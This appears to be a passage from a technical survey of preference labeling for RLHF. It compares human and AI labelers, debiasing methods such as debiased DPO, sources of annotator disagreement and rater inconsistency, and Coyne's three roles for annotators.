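In a language model experiment, nobody knows the true quality of every response. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) by training a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task, a hand-written reward function scored every movement. The synthetic labeler always chose the higher-scoring movement in each pair, while the human label was the majority choice of 50 people who watched both.

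In the first round, both kinds of labeler judged the same movements. The table shows how often their labels matched and how well the resulting policies performed, where 1.0 is the performance of a policy trained on the reward function itself.

| Task | Matching labels | Policy from human labels | Policy from synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
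| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The two policies were most alike on running, the task where the labels matched least. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that similar performance doesn't require strong agreement between labels. But three tasks is a small sample, and running is hard to learn. Even the policy trained on the true reward had probably made little progress this early in training, so it was easy to match.

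More surprisingly, human labels produced better policies than synthetic labels on all three tasks. The researchers measured performance with the same reward function that produced the synthetic labels, so those labels were correct by definition. They suggest that people did better because they could call a pair a tie, whereas the synthetic labeler always picked a winner, even when the two options were nearly equal. An AI labeler's soft labels can also show that a pair is close to a tie.

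By the end of ten rounds of labeling, the advantage had reversed. Policies trained on human labels averaged 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 on the three tasks, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for those trained on synthetic labels. People agreed with one another much more by then than at the start, so their rising agreement didn't make their labels better for training. In a separate test, training on the 100 pairs with the highest human agreement gave worse results for standing and walking than training on 100 random pairs.

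These experiments show that the agreement rate can be a poor guide to the trained policy even when the right answers are known. They provide little evidence about whether a language model is a safe labeler. The synthetic labeler had no bias toward length or flattery that a policy could exploit, and the figure learned from 1,000 labels about its movements rather than tens of thousands of labels about text.

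### Gains from a stronger critic

A policy can also improve for reasons that have little to do with label quality. Developers of open models often first fine-tuned on answers from a "teacher" such as GPT-3.5, then collected preference labels from a stronger "critic" such as GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the second step helped because of the feedback or because it was the first time the policy learned from the stronger model.

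Researchers trained several open models on the same set of user requests. In the usual setup, each model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training. This feedback typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 provided both the answers to imitate and the preference labels, the feedback added little or nothing. They found the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

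The critic that produced the training labels was also the final judge and used the same prompt, so the labels matched the judge's preferences about as closely as labels can. Imitation still did at least as well as training on those labels.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses typically rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on error-free labels for 500,000 pairs of its own responses improves it, but less than imitating the teacher does. The student rarely writes an excellent response, so few of the labeled pairs contain one for training to reinforce.

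The same labels helped some models much more than others. When both were trained on GPT-4's labels for responses written by Llama 7B, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 68.5% and Llama 7B reached 45.0%. Using Mistral's responses instead changed each win rate by less than three percentage points.

The finding rests on GPT-4's ratings as the measure of success and on models from 2023 and early 2024. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending it to human feedback, because people judge good answers more easily than they write them. A stronger critic also can't be the whole explanation, since Google's smallest labeler improved a policy of its own size.

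Later work has had similar results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs whose preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on the original data, which used much stronger models. The preferred answers didn't have to be excellent, only better than the rejected ones. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), written criticism from a model that solved 40% of a set of competition math problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%. However, criticism contains far more information than a preference label, and the gain is equivalent to solving two more of the 60 problems.

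### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If consistent errors are the main danger, a developer could use a small set of human labels to measure them and subtract their effect. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this with a method called debiased DPO. The method uses AI labels on a large number of response pairs, N, and both human and AI labels on a smaller number, n.

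Let ℓ be the DPO loss on one pair, which is low when training has moved the policy towards the labeled winner and away from the loser. The corrected objective is

average of ℓ(AI label) over the N pairs − average of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the n pairs.

The first part is ordinary training on AI labels. The second estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss. Suppose a policy's average loss is 0.60 on the large set. On the small set, it is 0.58 with the AI labels and 0.66 with the human labels, so the AI labels make the policy look better than it is. The corrected loss is 0.60 − (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.68. Training minimizes this corrected loss.

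The weight w matters when the two sets contain different kinds of responses. A pair that is twice as likely to occur in the large set as in the small one has a weight of 2. If both sets come from the same model, every weight is 1.

The theory assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the policy can represent them. It also requires a limit on the policy's complexity, v, and on how rare any relevant response can be. If the weights are known, the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

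√(v / N) + √(v × d / n),

where d is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. Here the agreement rate does predict something useful about training, namely how many human labels the correction needs. With 22% disagreement, 2,200 human labels leave about as much error in the second term as 10,000 would with no AI help. But the paper assumes that disagreement is low given the content of each pair, which is stricter than a low average.

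In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI labeler, then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs. In a further test, a small Qwen model served as the AI labeler and a larger one stood in for human labelers. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The win rates in the table come from AI judges.

| Training labels | Summaries, flipped labels | Dialogue, flipped labels | Dialogue, small Qwen labeler |
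|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Mixed, uncorrected | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Mixed, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| All human or stand-in labels | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss from flipped labels and about 60% of the loss from the small Qwen labeler's labels. The last column is more relevant because the method is meant to correct bias, and random flips are noise. Even in that column, the "human" labels came from a model that also judged the results. The comparison also omits a policy trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels, so it is unclear how much the AI labels contributed.

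The framework's second method drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. In a test with two models that agreed on 78% of summary pairs, the correction raised the win rate only from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% with all trusted labels.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, identify a weakness in this kind of correction. A few human labels give a noisy estimate of the bias, and no number of extra AI labels can reduce that noise. They therefore apply only part of the correction when the AI labels seem good. With unlimited AI labels, the best share is

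a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the AI bias in the training signal and S/n is the noise in a full correction. If B² equals S/n, the best choice is to apply half the correction, which also halves the expected squared error. As the bias or the number of human labels grows, the share approaches one. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training, and report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels are scarce. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

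All of these corrections treat the human labels as the target. Suppose Anthropic had corrected its AI harmlessness labels with a few thousand labels from its earlier crowdworkers, who tended to reward evasive refusals. The correction would have removed the AI labeler's preference for explained refusals as bias. The resulting policy would have been closer to the crowdworkers' choices but worse by Anthropic's own standard.

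The formula works just as well with labels from doctors, or from crowdworkers who have received better instructions. A developer can use it to move a policy towards the judgments of whichever group they trust, but they have to choose the group first.

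## What human labels are meant to represent

A developer can correct AI labels towards the judgments of any group of people, but matching a group's labels is useful only if they represent something worth knowing, such as which response is more accurate or what the public would accept. Labels that people clicked arbitrarily because they were tired don't meet that condition. What a label represents depends partly on how reliably people give it and partly on what the developer wanted people to contribute.

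### Researchers, experts and crowdworkers

Two of the three tasks in Google's RLAIF study used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared crowdworkers' labels on about 320 pairs from this dataset with labels from Anthropic's own researchers. The two groups agreed on 63%, which was low compared with similar projects. The dataset left out pairs on which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. But the researchers suspected that these 320 pairs were unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

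An agreement rate of 63% between researchers and crowdworkers has several possible explanations. If one response in each pair is better and the two groups make independent mistakes, each group could be right about 75% of the time. Alternatively, the researchers could always be right and the crowdworkers right on 63% of pairs. Or neither response may be better in many pairs, and both groups may have accurately reported their own tastes.

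Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not try to make them agree with its researchers. It selected them for the quality of their writing and conversations, not their labels. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The company hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

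There is some evidence that the crowd's labels contained a shared signal. The largest reward model, trained on those labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. As in the simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model may have removed some of the noise in individual labels. But with 320 pairs, such a small difference could be due to chance.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared highly educated in-house labelers with several rounds of training to people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs and could call a pair equal. They gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group picked a winner and the other called the pair equal.

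The researchers also had an AI labeler, based mainly on GPT-4, judge 85 pairs. It agreed with the experts on 64% of them and with the public on 44%. The paper's main text unfairly compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, which makes the AI labeler look slightly less reliable than the public. The comparison is unfair because the 85 pairs came mainly from cases where the experts and the public had disagreed.

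On the 85 pairs, the AI labeler agreed with the experts 64% of the time and with the public 44% of the time, so its agreement with "human labels" depends on whose labels are used. The published figures imply that it agreed with only the experts on 20–29% of the pairs and with only the public on at most 9%. Jha found the opposite tendency in three open-weight models.

### Why people disagree

Reward-model training usually treats disagreement between people as noise around a single true preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in two datasets that kept every person's label. In MultiPref, the dataset Jha used, four people labeled each pair. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response. People favored different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even without counting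 pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why labelers disagreed. A pair could have several reasons. The most common was response length, found in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53. Other reasons included vague prompts, formatting and different views about when a chatbot should refuse. Errors in the responses were a reason in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not mistakes by the labelers.

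They may be right, but reading a pair of responses shows only what people could have disagreed about. Many pairs differ in length, so length would seem to explain many disagreements even if some were careless mistakes. The researchers who sorted the same cases agreed only moderately about the reasons (kappa just under 0.6).

Reward model scores tend to obscure disagreement among human labelers. One public model, Skywork, gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where people agreed and 76% on pairs that most people had called a tie. AI judges also consistently picked winners where people were split, which penalized chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or asking users to clarify vague ones. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label to predict a range of scores, and these models were better at telling divisive pairs from uncontroversial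 ones.

Human labels also depend on how a developer asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students labeled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two students on each pair. They chose between the two responses and, at a different time, rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. When choosing, the two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, counting "no preference" as an answer. Students' choices matched the choices implied by their own ratings 60% of the time.

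A student's two sets of answers differed about as much as the answers of two different students. Weighted kappa, which penalizes opposite choices more than a choice and a tie, was slightly higher within a student (0.50) than between students (0.40). Most pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are inherently ambiguous, and that disagreement depends mainly on the format and on who labels.

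That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Random errors would also fall on different pairs each time, and no student repeated the same task in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. The researchers also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so two students could have disagreed because they interpreted it differently, even if each was consistent.

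### Whether a label records a preference at all

These studies mostly assume that the person had a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this is often untrue, particularly for questions about values. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people make different choices about a treatment when told that its survival rate is 90% than when told that its mortality rate is 10%, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

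In PRISM, some people rated the same reply more than once and gave it very different scores. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 one time and 15 another.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

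How common such inconsistency is remains less clear. The typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs, but the researchers matched the pairs on similar prompts, so some of the responses may have deserved different scores. The PluriHarms figure was 37%, but it came from seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differed in harmfulness, so a careful person should have rated them differently.

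*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a study that secretly swapped people's preferences between texts. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. They may have had no firm preference, or forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Replacing people with AI judges would not obviously help, since the fifteen judges Wu tested detected swaps mostly by shallow text matching.

A person's preferences may also shift with their state when they label, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes. This is hard to check in existing datasets, which typically record the prompt, the responses and the choice but don't reliably identify the labeler.

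### Removing the inconsistent raters

The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To identify those raters, the researchers first grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, using three language models and keeping only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five ratings, they then calculated

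inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random samples of that rater's scores.

A value near 0 means the rater scored everything in the theme about the same. A value of 1 means the scores within the theme varied as much as the rater's scores overall.

The researchers split the raters at the median by consistency, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also simulated panels of five raters, which judged each request harmful or not by majority vote, with a threshold of 50 points. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict than panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

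The strongest reply is that this ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer twice. It compares scores for different requests on the same theme, which may differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Take two raters who each score five requests about violence and five about public records:

- Rater A gives 90 to every request about violence and 10 to every request about records.
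- Rater B also gives 10 to every request about records, but judges the violent ones individually and gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

On violence, A's inconsistency is 0 and B's is about 1.1, which seems no better than random answering. Yet B may be the more careful of the two, and might give exactly the same scores a week later. B's average score is also lower (30, compared with A's 50). People who distinguish between mild and serious requests could therefore look both inconsistent and permissive, which would produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias in unstable judgments.

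The 18.6% figure is good evidence that small panels' harm labels depend on who is on the panel. It doesn't show that the removed raters had no real preferences, or that the remaining ones were right. Ghafouri and colleagues report that most raters' scores varied less within themes than random grouping would predict, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. The ratings also aren't preference labels. The researchers accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

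Repeating some questions would be a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each person 5–8% of their items twice, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would expose people who answer at random, but not someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

They also warn that high agreement between human labels and an AI labeler's is meaningless when people have no real preference. This is slightly overstated, because if people answered at random, no labeler could match more than about half of their answers. If 30% of human labels were random and an AI labeler matched all the others, it would agree on 85% of pairs. High agreement therefore shows that the human labels follow some pattern, but the pattern may be a response to wording or length instead of a preference that people would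 stand by.

### Three roles for a human label

Even perfectly consistent labels can serve different purposes. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators.

Under the first, *extension*, people apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI described its 2022 InstructGPT project this way, saying it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. It tested applicants for the labeling work on sensitive material and tended to reject those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under extension, a designer who thinks a label is wrong has no reason not to overrule it.

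Under the second, *evidence*, labels give the designers reason to change their minds. They can be evidence about facts, such as whether a statement is true, or about a community's views, such as what it finds offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early dataset here because of the freedom its crowdworkers had.

Under the third, *authority*, people's choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares the group making the choices to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer even if the developer disagrees. He argues that the group must be a random or representative sample of the population to have this authority, so a single annotator does not have it. He adds that the developer probably has to agree to be bound.

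Developers seldom make the annotators' role clear. Under the InstructGPT instructions, annotators had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they were left to guess whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or community standards. Coyne suggests that this guesswork may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

The annotators' role also determines whether low agreement is a problem. On Coyne's account, checking agreement makes sense when annotators are extending the designers' judgment or tracking facts, because they should converge on one standard. It does not make sense when they represent a community or exercise authority, because they are then entitled to differ. By this reasoning, the disagreement on 39% of MultiPref pairs would be a defect if the labels were meant as factual judgments, but could be accurate if they were meant to record public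 taste.

Representing a divided public is hard even with reliable labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that when users have different preferences, it isn't clear that training on their comparisons satisfies them even on average. One difficulty is that a comparison records which response a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose two users value response A two points more than response B, while a third values it ten points less. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first two choose A 88% of the time and the third almost never does. A wins 59% of the pooled comparisons, although B has the higher total value for the group.

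How much this matters in practice is unsettled. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards, and defend RLHF as a decent way to serve users' average interests.

### Constitutional AI as a mixture

Constitutional AI uses no human labels for harm, but Coyne finds a mixture of these roles in it. The designers extend their own judgment when they choose the principles. When the model applies a principle to a response, it provides evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean and how people use them. That evidence may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or both. The model's part could also resemble authority, depending on what the model relies on. Coyne also says that such mixtures are often incoherent in ordinary RLHF.

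In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles, and the model extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'.

Coyne's distinction also applies to Anthropic's changed evaluation instructions, though he does not say so. Crowdworkers who followed the new rule against evasive responses were partly applying the company's judgment rather than giving independent evidence about it.

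### What a match with AI labels would show

Coyne does not apply his three models to agreement between AI and human labels. What follows is inference from his definitions.

If labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the relevant measure is how often the AI labeler agrees with the designers, and agreement with crowdworkers is an unreliable substitute. On Anthropic's data, PaLM 2 agreed with the crowd on about 70% of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd on 63%. If both figures held for the same pairs, PaLM 2 could have agreed with the researchers on anywhere from 33% to 93% of them. If the two disagreed with the crowd independently, the figure would be about 55%. A developer who wants labels to extend its own judgment would learn more by labeling a few hundred pairs itself and comparing the AI labels with those.

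The same point affects how to read Google's results on summaries. Coyne counts the OpenAI project that produced the summary labels as a case of extension, because its researchers defined a good summary by their own judgment. He counts Anthropic's dialogue labels as evidence. Google's study measured agreement the same way on both, but the 78% agreement on summaries matters mainly as an indirect sign that the AI labels match the judgment of OpenAI's researchers.

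If human labels are evidence about facts, an AI labeler's agreement with them adds support only to the extent that its errors are independent of the human labelers' errors.

If labels are evidence about a community's views, independence matters less. A model may be good at detecting what a community finds offensive because it learned from that community's writing. But the people it is compared with have to represent that community, which about 20 prolific crowdworkers are unlikely to do. The labeler also has to show where people disagree, which the models in the study of moral comparisons failed to do.

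If human labels carry authority, an AI labeler that perfectly predicted a representative panel's choices would still lack the panel's authority, just as correctly forecasting every vote in a parliament does not give someone a vote there. The panel's authority comes from who its members are and how the developer selected them. Coyne lists consent among the possible sources of authority, so people could perhaps authorize a model to decide for them. The model's accuracy would be a good reason to authorize it, but its authority would come from their consent.

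Coyne recommends separating the questions that labelers answer and choosing a role for each. The table's first two columns give his examples, and the last column is inference.

| Question | Role Coyne recommends | What would make AI agreement informative |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | A match with the designers |
| Is its advice about a medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | A match with people who make different mistakes |
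| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | Evidence about community views | A match with how a representative group divides |
| Should it take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | The public's authorization, since a match alone gives no standing |

The first row is debatable. Coyne relies on the designers' property rights and intellectual ownership, but users have to read the chatbot's answers every day and arguably have a claim to be heard about its tone.

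### Preferred and better

A preference label supports the descriptive claim that someone preferred one response to another on a particular occasion. "This response is better" is a normative claim about which response the chatbot ought to give. People can easily confuse the two claims because they often go together.

Anthropic's early data includes cases where crowdworkers preferred responses that didn't meet the standard they were given. The company told them that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. If an AI labeler that can't open links preferred the same responses, its labels would agree with the human labels and accurately reflect what people prefer, but both sets of labels would favor responses with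 broken links.

The reward model trained on these labels made a similar mistake. One test prompt asked how US presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a search. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the second response, while Anthropic's researchers had marked the first as better. The model's other two confident mistakes on the test also favored a polished, misleading response over an honest admission of ignorance. A human had written the misleading response about elections, and the reward model had been trained only on responses written by models, which may have made this error more likely.

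When people and an AI labeler both prefer response A, we can conclude that A is better only by assuming that the responses people prefer in these conditions tend to be better. Adding more labelers who agree makes it more certain that A is widely preferred, but doesn't support that assumption.

The premise that a preference is evidence of quality is more plausible for some questions than for others. If two people want gift advice of different lengths, a good length may be mostly a matter of what each of them likes. On factual questions, the premise holds only if people can tell which answer is right. On questions of harm, it can fail even for well-informed people. Someone who wants to get into a neighbor's wifi may prefer the answer that explains how, and may be right that it is more useful, but that answer harms the neighbor.

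A preference label records what people preferred with the information and time they had. This can differ from what they would prefer if they were informed and had thought about it, which is how a defender of preference labels might define "better". A developer could check for a difference by telling people which links in the responses are dead and asking them to choose again. If they change their minds, the original label was a poor guide to their informed preference, and so was any AI label that matched it.

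An AI labeler can be asked which response people would prefer or which response is better. But developers who choose a labeler or prompt by its agreement with human labels, as Google's researchers did, select for the ability to predict preferences. On the pairs with broken links, a labeler that opened the links and marked those responses down would have a lower agreement rate than one that didn't open them.
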